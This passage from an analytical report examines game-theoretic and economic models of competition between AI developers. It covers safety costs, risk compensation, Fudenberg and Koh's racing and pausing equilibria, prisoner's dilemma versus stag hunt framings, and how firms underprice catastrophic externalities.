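Whatever their rivals do, developers will carry out safety work that doesn't slow them down, so the existence of such work doesn't refute the race argument. Competition affects the measures that do slow them down, and we can't infer the size of that slowdown from the success of human feedback.

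### The 2013 model with a cheaper tradeoff

The following variation on the model in Armstrong and colleagues' paper is this report's own. It changes a team's score from *c − s* to *c − ks*, where *k* is how much each unit of safety lowers the score. With *μ* = 1, taking full precautions lowers the score by *k* times the difference in skill between the weakest and strongest possible teams.

When no team knows anyone's capability, a team that cuts its safety now gains *k* times as much in score as before, so the equilibrium becomes

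*s* = *μ*/(*ken*),

which for two teams with *μ* = 1 and full enmity is 1/(2*k*), with a maximum of 1. The other two versions of the model change in the same way, since cheaper safety is equivalent to a higher *μ*. The chance of disaster for two such teams is:

| Price of full safety (*k*) | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
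| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

At *k* = 0.5 the teams in the first column take full precautions, although the contest is still winner-take-all. Whether there is a race to the bottom therefore depends on *k*, which nobody has measured. Full precautions require a smaller *k* when there are more teams. With five teams and no information, *k* must be 0.2 or less.

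The published overheads can't be put directly into this table. A filter that uses 1 percent more computing does not make *k* equal to 0.01, because it guards against only one kind of misuse, which is far short of full safety. Later precautions may also add more overhead than earlier ones. If the last few add the most, teams will stop when they reach them, however little the earlier ones added.

### Whether cheaper safety makes developers bolder

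In the table, making safety cheaper never raises the risk. In a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, much of the benefit of cheaper safety can disappear. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces the model with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems with human values, and every company learns it, yet the systems that companies deploy some years later are as risky as before.

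The explanation is risk compensation, in which people take more risk when an activity becomes safer. After the breakthrough, a company can keep its performance and enjoy more safety, or keep its old level of risk and gain performance. Competition pushes it towards performance, which can cancel the whole safety gain. A company already at the limit of performance, where going further costs too much, cannot make this trade, so the safety improvement always reduces its risk. Oddly, this means that safety research may help most when companies are careless, since careless companies are the ones likely to be at the limit.

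In some versions of the model, total risk ends up higher than it was before the breakthrough. This happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the model uses a particular rule for who wins. Modeling Cooperation calls the result "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

The effect does not require competition. *Notes on risk compensation* models a single lab that decides how capable an AI to deploy after other people have done the safety work. In an example of this kind, the lab gets 1 + *C* if it deploys capability *C* and nothing goes wrong, and 0 if there is a catastrophe. The 1 is the value of life without AI. The chance of survival is e^(−*C*/*S*), where *S* is the amount of safety work.

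| Safety work (*S*) | Capability the lab chooses | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if *C* cannot exceed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 0.90 |

With little safety work, AI is too dangerous to be worth deploying, so the lab doesn't deploy it and everyone survives. More safety work makes deployment worthwhile and survival less likely. The lab isn't making a mistake, because its expected payoff rises from 1 in the first row to about 4 in the last. If capability has a ceiling, as in the right-hand column, safety work first makes survival less likely and then more likely. The post suggests that aviation followed this path. Nobody would fly regularly in planes as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so safer planes at first meant more crashes, and later improvements made each flight much safer.

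The two tables disagree because their models make different assumptions about what safety progress does. In the variation on the 2013 model, a team with no precautions scores *c* no matter how much precautions would lower its score, so progress helps only careful teams and makes care more attractive. In the single-lab model, a lab that deploys nothing is perfectly safe whatever the state of safety research. Progress makes each further step in capability less dangerous, so the lab takes more steps. A cheaper filter for an existing model seems to fit the 2013 model. A technique that let developers control far more powerful systems would fit the single-lab model better. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that learning from human feedback may have had some of this effect by making labs comfortable releasing more capable models, but leaves open whether the effect is large or small in AI.

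In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) go further and argue that safety measures may be dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but not prevent the fall, so giving it to her would be wrong. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises.

1. A safety failure will certainly happen, where a failure means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
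2. The more powerful AI is at its first failure, the more harm we should expect.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle in which safety measures only delay a certain failure until AI is more powerful and the damage is greater, so we should not take them. They sort the replies by the premise each rejects. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety may improve faster than danger grows. Others accept that failure will come but look for ways to limit its damage, as a net does for a falling climber. Holists look beyond the single failure, since people may learn from it or gain enough from AI beforehand to outweigh it.

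The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Suppose a failure without safety measures does 10 units of harm, and a later failure with them does 100. The measures are harmful only if the chance of the later failure is above 10 percent. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the potential harm may grow without limit, in which case safety must become almost perfect even though fallible people write the rules and the code. That is a fair answer to a complacent optimist, but it holds only if harm keeps growing. They concede in a footnote that if damage has a maximum, the argument stops applying once AI is powerful enough that a failure might cause that much damage. From then on, postponing the failure doesn't make it worse.

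This argument assumes that safety work speeds developers up, whereas the race argument assumes that it slows them down. Both can be true, because a company that takes more precautions this month may release later, while a field that learns how to make AI safe will build more powerful systems over the years. But anyone who uses both arguments needs to specify which safety work they mean in each.

### What the belief borrows from other industries

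Several of these arguments rely on examples from outside AI. Modeling Cooperation supports its tradeoff by analogy with stock-market investors, who accept more risk for a higher return. *Notes on risk compensation* cites a 1975 study in which drivers offset most of the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously, and later studies of NASCAR racing, where the effect seems especially strong. The derivations would still hold without these cases, but there would be much less reason to think the effect is large.

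The examples are also not very close to AI. A driver who speeds because the car has better brakes risks their own life, while a developer that releases a more dangerous model puts much of the risk on strangers. That would probably make compensation stronger in AI. Racing may be a better comparison, since a little extra speed can decide who wins, but it assumes that being first is highly valuable, which a race argument is supposed to establish.

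One argument for the tradeoff doesn't rely on precedent from other industries. According to *There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety*, for almost any agent that achieves a goal safely, another agent achieves more of it unsafely. This is plausible because adding a constraint can never improve the best available option. But developers can choose only among the agents they know how to build, and the safer of these sometimes also performs better, as with written reasoning. The argument includes no estimate of how much the safety constraint reduces capability.

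The history of nuclear engineering does not clearly support the tradeoff either. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) write that American researchers devised the first formal methods of risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union. They object that people now use a supposed arms race with China to justify abandoning those methods. If they are right, intense rivalry and stricter safety standards once coexisted. But they are critics of the AI industry and regard the parallel between nuclear weapons and AI as largely unfounded, which limits how much anyone should rely on the example.

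They also note that governments have not agreed how much risk from AI is acceptable, which makes measurement difficult. In nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed a ceiling of about one death a year per 10,000 people. Without a similar figure for AI, nobody can say what full precautions would consist of or cost.

### What a proper measurement would need

Papers on safeguards rarely report enough to estimate the tradeoff. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) sorted papers on defences for AI agents by how they report costs. Only 18 (19.6 percent) gave figures for security, delay, usefulness and cost together, and the largest group discussed cost only in words or in theory. The survey also warns against ranking the defences by these figures, because the defences solve different problems on different workloads.

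Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the tradeoff in a setting as close as possible to real deployment. One test could run the same model on the same realistic tasks with and without a safety measure, and record how much the measure reduces risk and performance. Fable 5 before and after its August update would be a natural comparison.

To estimate *k*, a researcher would also have to convert costs into time. They would ask how many weeks later a developer would reach a given capability, or release a given model, if it took every precaution it knew of, including those it had rejected as too expensive. The researcher would then compare this delay with the gap between the strongest and weakest possible developers. If that gap were a year, full precautions would have to delay a developer by less than six months for the race to disappear between two bitter rivals who know neither their own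 capability nor each other's. With five such rivals, the delay would have to be less than about ten weeks.

Developers have most of the data needed to measure how much safety work slows them down. They have reason to exaggerate the slowdown when fighting a regulation and to understate it when selling a safeguard. An outside evaluator would therefore need access to internal release schedules and records of rejected safety measures, as well as the finished model.

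## Two-firm models in which racing or restraint can be stable

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh wrote two papers in 2026 about firms that, unlike the teams in the 2013 model, can respond to each other. In both papers, two firms watch each other while they develop AI, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. A firm in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can slow down, pause and speed up again, while a firm that stops in *Racing to Ruin* can never restart. Both papers work out the conditions under which the firms would race, instead of assuming that they will.

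### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose a speed between 0 (paused) and 1 (racing) at every moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so a year of racing adds one unit. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, strictly between 0 and 1. The threshold stands for the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared.

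There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes the threshold, a disaster can strike both firms, at a hazard rate that may grow with its distance above it. During a pause, the systems already built remain dangerous until the threshold catches up. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed *g*.

A firm with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *B*, earns profit at the rate exp(*αA* − *βB*). Its profit grows at rate *α* with its own progress and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms' profits grow at the rate *α* − *β* if they advance together at full speed. Development costs nothing.

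Suppose two firms are level with each other and exactly on the threshold, and each now earns 1 a year. They discount future profits at a rate *r*, and the hazard above the threshold is a constant *λ*.

1. If both pace, there is no risk and profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*). The stream of profits is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) to each firm.
2. If both race, profits grow at *α* − *β*, but each firm may lose everything at rate *λ*, which has the same effect as a higher discount rate. The stream is worth 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)).
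3. Pacing is at least as good when its denominator is no larger, which means *λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The discount rate cancels out. With *g* = 0.5 and *α* − *β* = 0.04 a year, the cutoff is a hazard of 2 percent a year. At that hazard, a pair of firms that raced for ten years would have an 18 percent chance of disaster, and they would be indifferent between that race and perfect safety.

The 0.04 is an illustration. If racing together doubled both firms' profits every year, *α* − *β* would be about 0.69 and the cutoff would be 35 percent a year. But the model covers growth this fast only if firms discount the future at more than 69 percent a year, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that *r* is larger than *α* − *β*.

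### Three regions

The comparison above shows what the two firms would prefer together, but each firm chooses only its own speed. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for equilibria in which each firm's speed depends on the current position (the two capabilities and the threshold) and neither firm could gain by deviating at any position, even one the firms never reach. They compare a racing strategy (always going at full speed) with a pacing strategy. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, the leader waits for it when waiting is worthwhile, and the firms pace when they are level on the threshold.

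The right-hand column of this table uses *g* = 0.5, *α* = 0.10 and *β* = 0.06.

| Hazard | What is stable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing. No equilibrium has level firms on the threshold pacing forever | Below 2% a year |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing | 2% to 5% |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing. Racing everywhere is not an equilibrium | Above 5% |

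If the hazard rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

The lower cutoff matches the joint comparison because each firm can guarantee itself at least the joint-racing payoff. A firm that races from a level start never falls behind, so it faces the same risk as in a joint race, and a slower rival only increases its profit. When the joint-racing payoff is higher than the pacing payoff, no understanding to pace can hold.

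The upper cutoff comes from a different calculation, in which a leader on the threshold faces a rival that will race whatever happens. The rival's progress reduces the leader's payoff by the same amount whether or not the leader slows down, so *β* drops out. By pacing, the leader gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*α* and avoids the hazard *λ* for as long as it stays ahead, so it slows down if *λ* is larger than (1 − *g*)*α*. The calculation applies only to a leader because a firm that is level with a racing rival can't reduce the risk by slowing down alone.

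The two cutoffs are (1 − *g*)*β* apart. The more each firm's progress hurts the other, the wider the range of hazards at which racing and pacing are both stable.

In the paper's example from that range, *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5, the effective hazard is 0.9, and a leader sits on the threshold with a small lead. If the leader races at once, its future profits are worth 0.345 for each unit of its current profit rate. If it paces until the rival catches up and the rival then races on, they are worth 0.340. If the rival joins it in pacing, the paper's formula gives 0.370. Pacing is therefore more profitable than racing only if the leader expects the rival to pace too.

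A threat can also sustain restraint if both firms pace until one races, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this works for a much wider class of profit functions, including cases where the two firms have different ones. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, permanent pacing is an equilibrium outcome exactly when each firm prefers it to a joint race at every capability level they will reach.

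The starting position matters as much as the hazard. Suppose the discount rate is 10 percent, the hazard is 3 percent a year, and the other numbers are those in the table. This hazard is in the middle region, so pacing is stable for firms on the threshold. But if two level firms are already above it, they will wait at most about 2.6 years for safety to catch up, which is the wait needed if they are 1.3 years of full-speed development past the threshold. If they are further ahead than that, the growth they would lose and the hazard they would still face while waiting outweigh the benefit, so they race forever.

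A higher hazard, greater patience and faster safety progress all favour pacing, although patience does not affect the cutoffs when the hazard is constant. Fast safety progress alone does not eliminate the racing equilibrium. When risk is proportional to the distance above the threshold, racing stays stable for small enough risks even as *g* approaches 1.

The safest equilibrium can be less profitable than a riskier one. For some values in the middle region, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing.

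### Hidden progress

In the models so far, each firm sees the other's capability immediately. Real companies use AI systems internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Only deployed capability earns profit, creates risk and is visible to the rival. A firm that secretly races during a lag of *L* years therefore gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can react, and it may keep that lead permanently.

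Below the lower cutoff, pacing still fails at any lag, and above the upper cutoff it survives any lag. In between, it survives only if the lag is short enough. For a constant hazard of 3 percent and the values used above, their formula gives a limit of about 4.8 years, far longer than any company is likely to keep a model to itself. If a year of racing matters much more to a firm's relative position, with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.96, joint growth is still 4 percent and the lower cutoff is still 2 percent, but the limit falls to about three months. Two industries whose total profits look the same could therefore need very different amounts of disclosure.

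Both firms racing is an equilibrium at every lag, so disclosure makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator working inside the company, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

In this model, firms that start level on the threshold and see each other's progress at once are never in a prisoner's dilemma. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, both prefer racing together to pacing together, and if it is above that cutoff, pacing together is an equilibrium. The dilemma returns when the hazard is between the cutoffs and the lag in seeing each other's progress is too long. Under this model, an argument that AI companies "would all prefer to slow down but can't" therefore has to show hidden progress or pessimistic expectations, because competition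 alone does not produce that situation.

### When stopping is permanent

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from remarks by the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic that they would favour a pause if every rival paused too. In its model, each firm develops at full speed until it stops for good. The hazard depends on how advanced the leading technology is and disappears once both firms have stopped, because the danger lies in crossing an unknown line during development and technology already built is safe.

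If each firm sees the other stop immediately, the final level of technology lies between two points.

The lower point is where a monopolist, here a firm whose rival never got beyond the starting level, would stop. That firm stops when another moment of development would raise its profit by a smaller proportion than the hazard would take away. Two competing firms go at least as far, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that a stronger rival never reduces a firm's proportional gain from further progress.

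The upper point is where a firm would stop if it wrongly believed that its rival was about to stop. When two firms are level, each overestimates the gain from continuing, because it counts the customers it would take and ignores the rival's matching progress. Neither continues past the point where even this overestimated gain is less than the hazard. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop, will then be the only one still going, and will also want to stop.

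In one of the paper's examples, each firm earns a share of a prize that grows at a rate of 0.3 with the firm's own technology, and the share depends on which firm is ahead. The hazard of disaster starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows at a rate of 0.4. With the weight on relative position set at 1, the paper's formulas give the following stopping points. I used the hazard to calculate the chance of disaster before each one.

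| Stopping rule | Technology level at the stop | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| The best common stopping date for the pair | 1.0 | 22% |
| Monopolist | 1.9 | 44% |
| Firm that thinks its rival is about to stop | 3.5 | 78% |

The top row comes from the paper's expression for the value of a coordinated stop and is not one of the paper's two limits. It shows that "monopolist" is a slightly misleading name, because the monopolist in the model still gains share at the expense of its backward rival and so goes further than a single owner of both firms would. Even the most cautious equilibrium in this example is therefore riskier than what the firms would choose together. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct for these values, one firm plans to stop first, but both end up stopping together at 3.5.

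### Slow news and doubtful rivals

Suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and the risk continues. If the news is slow enough, racing forever, which makes disaster certain, becomes an equilibrium, although equilibria in which both firms stop still exist. With faster news, both firms eventually stop, but each would like the other to stop first. In the model, this war of attrition pushes the technology past the upper point by an amount that shrinks in proportion as the average delay gets shorter.

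In one worked example, the hazard is 1 per unit of time, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster in each unit. Racing forever becomes stable only if news is delayed by more than 15 units on average. When the danger is that great and each firm is sure its rival would respond, slow news alone is a weak threat to restraint.

Doubt about the rival is more damaging. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be a "crazy" type that never stops. Leaders of an AI company who thought the hazard was negligible would behave the same way. In the same example, for each unit of current profit, both firms stopping now is worth 10, racing forever 1.18, and stopping beside a rival that never stops 0.74. With an average delay of 2 units, the possible levels of trust divide into three zones.

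- If each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9 percent, every equilibrium is a race until disaster.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, willing firms may stop together at once, or they may race forever. Both are equilibria, and nobody wants to be the only one to stop.
- Above 17 percent, stopping first can pay, and the model limits the chance that two willing firms race forever. At 50 percent trust the limit is about 4 percent.

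The required trust is low because the danger is extreme and stopping removes all of it. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1 and nothing else changes, there is no middle zone under the formulas, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster unless trust exceeds about 38 percent.

Better transparency can prevent firms from stopping together. At a trust level of about 8 percent, the firms in the example can stop together if news takes longer than 2.3 units to arrive on average. If the average delay is between 0.6 and 2.3, they cannot, because news arrives quickly enough that each firm would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Below 0.6, news arrives so quickly that stopping first becomes worthwhile. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster disclosure only helps, but in that model each firm is sure how its rival will behave. Someone designing a disclosure rule would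 need to know which kind of doubt the companies have about each other.

The results also depend on the risk disappearing when firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh sketch a version in which a technology stays dangerous after development ends. Firms then stop only if further progress would add enough danger, and raising the hazard equally at every level makes them race for longer because they have less of a future to protect. Existing systems also stay dangerous in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, but a higher hazard favours restraint there because the safety threshold eventually catches up with them. So whether a higher hazard makes firms more careful depends partly on whether they expect safety research to make their existing systems safe.

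### Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each firm does better by racing whatever its rival does, so restraint requires penalties. A stag hunt is a coordination game, in which each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to choose. Two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone, and each prefers the stag if the other will help and the rabbit if not. An agreement on restraint then needs assurance more than penalties, because a player who is confident that the other will cooperate has no reason to cheat.

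People often take the AI race to be a prisoner's dilemma, and a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon uses the term in its title, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Katzke and Futerman (2025) instead call the contest between states to build superintelligence a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner and Hunter Ash. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that arms control would be unstable because either side could easily break out and race ahead. Ash wrote in 2026 that deterrence can't work for AI as it does for nuclear weapons, because a side that loses the race cannot retaliate, and that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 percent.

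In the essay's model, two sides each choose to build superintelligence or pause. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds and keeps control of its AI, it gets *W* and the other gets −*W*. If the builder loses control, both get the doom payoff *D*, a large negative number. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. The winner loses control with probability *q*.

When the other side builds, building is always better than pausing, because pausing leaves the danger unchanged and guarantees defeat. When the other side pauses, building is worth (1 − *q*)*W* + *qD*. Pausing is better when this is negative, which happens once *q* is above *W*/(*W* + |*D*|). If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. Ash's 50 percent is right only if doom is as bad as winning is good.

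The algebra is correct, and the crossover doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race. But the essay grants that assurance is the hard part, and its payoffs show how hard it is. This table sets *W* at 10 and *D* at −90 and shows how likely a rival must be to pause for pausing to be the better choice.

| Chance of doom (*q*) | Build alone | Pause while the rival builds | Both build | Confidence needed in the rival's pause |
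|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | −14 | −4.5 | None is enough |
| 12% | −2 | −19.6 | −10.8 | 81% |
| 20% | −10 | −26 | −18 | 44% |
| 50% | −40 | −50 | −45 | 11% |

The game becomes a stag hunt at *q* = 10 percent, but just above that point a government would need to be almost sure that its rival would hold back. Ash's worry about losing matters here because, if losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the confidence needed at *q* = 20 percent rises from 44 to 62 percent, although the crossover stays at 10 percent. So Ash is wrong that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma unless doom is more likely than not, but right that a secret programme could defeat an agreement. Inspection is the remedy for secret programmes, but the essay gives no estimate of how well it would work.

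The argument depends mostly on the ratio of *D* to *W*, which varies with who is making the decision. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calls a ratio of 9 conservative because doom probably means extinction. An objection in the comments was that winning could be as good as doom is bad, and that a leader might hope superintelligence would greatly extend their life. The author replied that most government decision-makers don't take life extension into account, though company chiefs might. The researcher Katja Grace had already written in Time in 2023 that which company wins may matter little to most people but a great deal to researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune. A company that considered doom no worse than losing a prize it had hoped to win would have a ratio of 1 and a crossover of 50 percent.

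The essay also assumes that pausing has no downside and that the decision is made only once. If delaying AI does have a downside, the crossover rises. In the main model, only the winner's AI can cause doom, so one side's restraint never makes anyone safer, and pausing is never the best choice regardless of what the other side does. The author notes that this changes if the loser's AI could also cause doom.

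The essay uses the Cold War as an illustration, but none of this depends on it. It treats building nuclear weapons as a prisoner's dilemma and launching them as a stag hunt. The example helps answer people who reason from the phrase "arms race", since even the standard precedent contains both games. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, relies on precedent when he cites the record of climate treaties to suggest that an AI treaty would fail. That record may be a fair warning about diplomacy, but it is not evidence about *W*, *D* or *q*.

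### What the models add and what they stipulate

In both models, whether competing firms race depends partly on a few quantities. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* these are the hazard, the speed of safety progress, the gain from a firm's own progress and the loss from a rival's. Racing and restraint can both be stable in the models under identical incentives, so a history of racing would not prove that the incentives force it. Neither paper estimates the quantities for actual AI companies, and both models assume several of their features rather than derive them.

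The argument for the upper point in *Racing to Ruin* extends to more firms if all of them see each other stop at once. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases both total speed and the risk of doom. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. But if one firm in the model can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course, its rivals should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds*.

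Both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers assume that firms maximise profit and, except in the result about threats, give the two firms the same profit function. A company with a large business outside AI, or one whose founders care mainly about being first, would have different cutoffs from its rival, and a cautious firm might face a rival for which racing is simply better.

The model assumes that everyone knows the hazard. In the example with a cutoff of 2 percent, a firm that believes the hazard is 1 percent would race, while a firm that believes it is 3 percent would be willing to pace. Disagreement on that scale seems likely, since nobody has a good way to measure the hazard.

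If profit grows exponentially with capability, each additional unit of capability always raises profit by the same proportion. If the returns to capability level off instead, the incentive to race weakens as firms advance, and they may stop sooner.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that safety progress raises the threshold at speed *g* whatever the firms do. If researchers need the newest models to study their dangers, a pause would also slow this rise, making waiting less valuable than the model implies. If the firms could raise *g* by spending more on safety research, they might not have to wait as long.

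The 2 percent cutoff describes only how much danger two companies would accept for their own sake, because it rests on the assumption that a disaster costs them only their profits.

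## Why developers may underprice a catastrophe that falls on everyone

A firm that counts only its own lost profits, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models do, will accept more risk than it would if it had to bear everyone's losses. This externality argument doesn't require a race with a fixed endpoint or even a rival, so it applies to a monopolist too.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a firm gains *G* by moving faster, which adds *δ* to the chance of a catastrophe. In a catastrophe the firm would lose *L* and everyone else would lose *H*. If the firm counts only its own losses, it moves faster whenever

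*G* > *δL*.

If it counted everyone's losses, it would move faster only when

*G* > *δ*(*L* + *H*).

Suppose a firm is worth $300 billion, a valuation that OpenAI had reached by 2025 according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), and a catastrophe would destroy the firm and kill 5 million people. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) puts the value of an American life at around $10 million, and at that rate the deaths amount to $50 trillion. Launching a product six months early would earn the firm $2 billion and add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of the catastrophe. The firm would gain more than its own expected loss of $0.3 billion, so it launches, even though the expected loss to everyone else is $50 billion.

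This firm would accept an added risk of up to 0.67 percent for $2 billion, but no more than 0.004 percent if it also had to pay for the deaths. The gap is the externality, and it follows arithmetically from the assumptions. Whether real developers behave this way depends on who makes the decision, what they stand to lose and how large *δ* is.

### How much of the harm developers count

Most people care at least a little about strangers. Suppose the firm's leaders give each dollar of other people's losses some fraction of the weight they give their own. How large that fraction must be for them to cancel the launch depends heavily on the risk.

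| Added chance of catastrophe | Weight on others' losses at which the firm holds back |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 3.4% |
| 0.5% | 0.2% |

At the risk in the example, the argument works only for people who care very little about strangers, but at a tenth of that risk, it also works for people who care about them a fair amount.

The table also shows why a developer's speed is poor evidence of selfishness. A leader who weights strangers' losses at 10 percent will launch if they think the risk is 0.01 percent and hold back if they think it is 0.1 percent. A leader who cares about strangers but thinks the risk is low can therefore make the same choice as one who cares little about them and thinks the risk is high. Optimism matters more when there are several firms, because if each estimates the danger honestly, the firm with the lowest estimate will go ahead first.

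Liability can make a firm count harm to others, but a court can't collect more than the firm has, which is $300 billion in the example. The firm could pay in full for an accident that kills 1,000 people, a loss of $10 billion, so a strict enough law would remove the externality. Reputation has a similar limit, because a firm can lose customers only if it survives the accident. Both do more to prevent moderate accidents than to prevent the largest ones.

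Fear for one's own life doesn't have that limit. For a wealthy executive who spends $4 million a year, about 100 times the American average, and expects to live another 40 years, the value of life under Jones's formulas depends on risk aversion, meaning how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as a person gets richer. The executive's life is worth about $1.7 billion to them if the coefficient of risk aversion is 1 and about $110 billion if it is 2. A 0.1 percent risk of death is therefore equivalent to losing either $1.7 million or about $110 million. If the executive owns 2 percent of the firm, the early launch earns them $40 million. So fear for their own life would be either a minor consideration or enough to stop the launch, depending on their risk aversion, which nobody has measured for the heads of AI companies.

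The size of *δ* is the hardest part to establish. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has put the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) leads to human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent. It also cites a social media post that gives Amodei's estimate as 10 to 25 percent. These are opinions about the total risk from AI, whereas *δ* is the risk that one decision adds. If 500 decisions contributed equally to a total risk of 10 percent, each would add 0.02 percentage points. A firm that ignored other people's losses would find each of those decisions profitable, even if its leaders found the total risk frightening.

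### Racing towards a bad outcome

A firm's own contribution to the danger also depends on what its rivals would do anyway. For this reason, developers in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* race despite a negative expected value once there are more than a critical number of them. Dziuda, a co-author, explains in a University of Chicago article on the paper that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

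A small example shows how this can happen. Two firms, A and B, can each race to build AGI or stay out. A successful AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it. It has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, in which each firm loses 30. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Each cell lists A's expected payoff first.

| | B stays out | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays out** | 0, 0 | −9, −2 |
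| **A races** | −2, −9 | −5.5, −5.5 |

Building AGI alone is worth 7 − 9 = −2, so neither firm would do it if it expected the other to stay out. But if B races, A loses 9 by staying out and only 5.5 by joining. The expected loss of 9 from the catastrophe is the same either way, so A's choice depends only on the half share of the 7 it would gain by joining.

Even if the catastrophe were ten times worse, A would still gain 3.5 by joining a race that B had already entered. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) generalises this point to the timing of deployment. The risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out, so the size of the catastrophe does not deter the race. The paper also cites work by Growiec and Prettner, who found that a higher existential risk makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in reducing it.

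The catastrophe cancels out of a firm's decision only if the danger is the same whoever deploys. If two firms racing are more dangerous than one, a firm that stays out lowers its own risk of death and bankruptcy, so the catastrophe gives it a reason not to race. The example is also a stag hunt, so the size of the catastrophe matters while both firms are staying out, because it makes racing alone unattractive. The claim that nothing deters a race is therefore strongest once firms with equally dangerous systems are already racing.

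Having more rivals increases a firm's return on cutting safety, assuming that its chance of winning is its share of the industry's total speed and that its safety depends on how it divides its budget. With two equal firms, one that raises its speed by 1 percent lifts its chance of winning from 50 to 50.25 percent. With ten, the chance rises from 10 to 10.09 percent. The second gain is smaller, but the lost safety matters only if the firm wins, which happens half the time with two firms and a tenth of the time with ten. For the same extra danger, the firm with nine rivals gets nearly twice the benefit. So firms in a crowded field put more into speed, which makes AGI more dangerous. With enough firms, AGI has negative value to the firms building it.

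In the paper, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it improves safety only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, it makes AGI more dangerous. The article explains that when there are few firms, extra resources may let them do safety work alongside capability work. Limits on computing power, which many people propose as a safety measure, could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a concentrated industry. The paper also finds that a cautious public project can help in some settings. Its results give companies a selfish reason to call for regulation, because rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to keep pace.

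This argument depends on two of the premises set out at the start: that firms place an enormous value on being first, and that resources spent on speed are unavailable for safety. The paper derives the other steps rather than assuming them.

### How fast society should want to go

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out how fast an economy should adopt a new technology, which gives a benchmark for judging whether developers move too fast. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may have a disastrous use. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and some sectors that have switched can't switch back.

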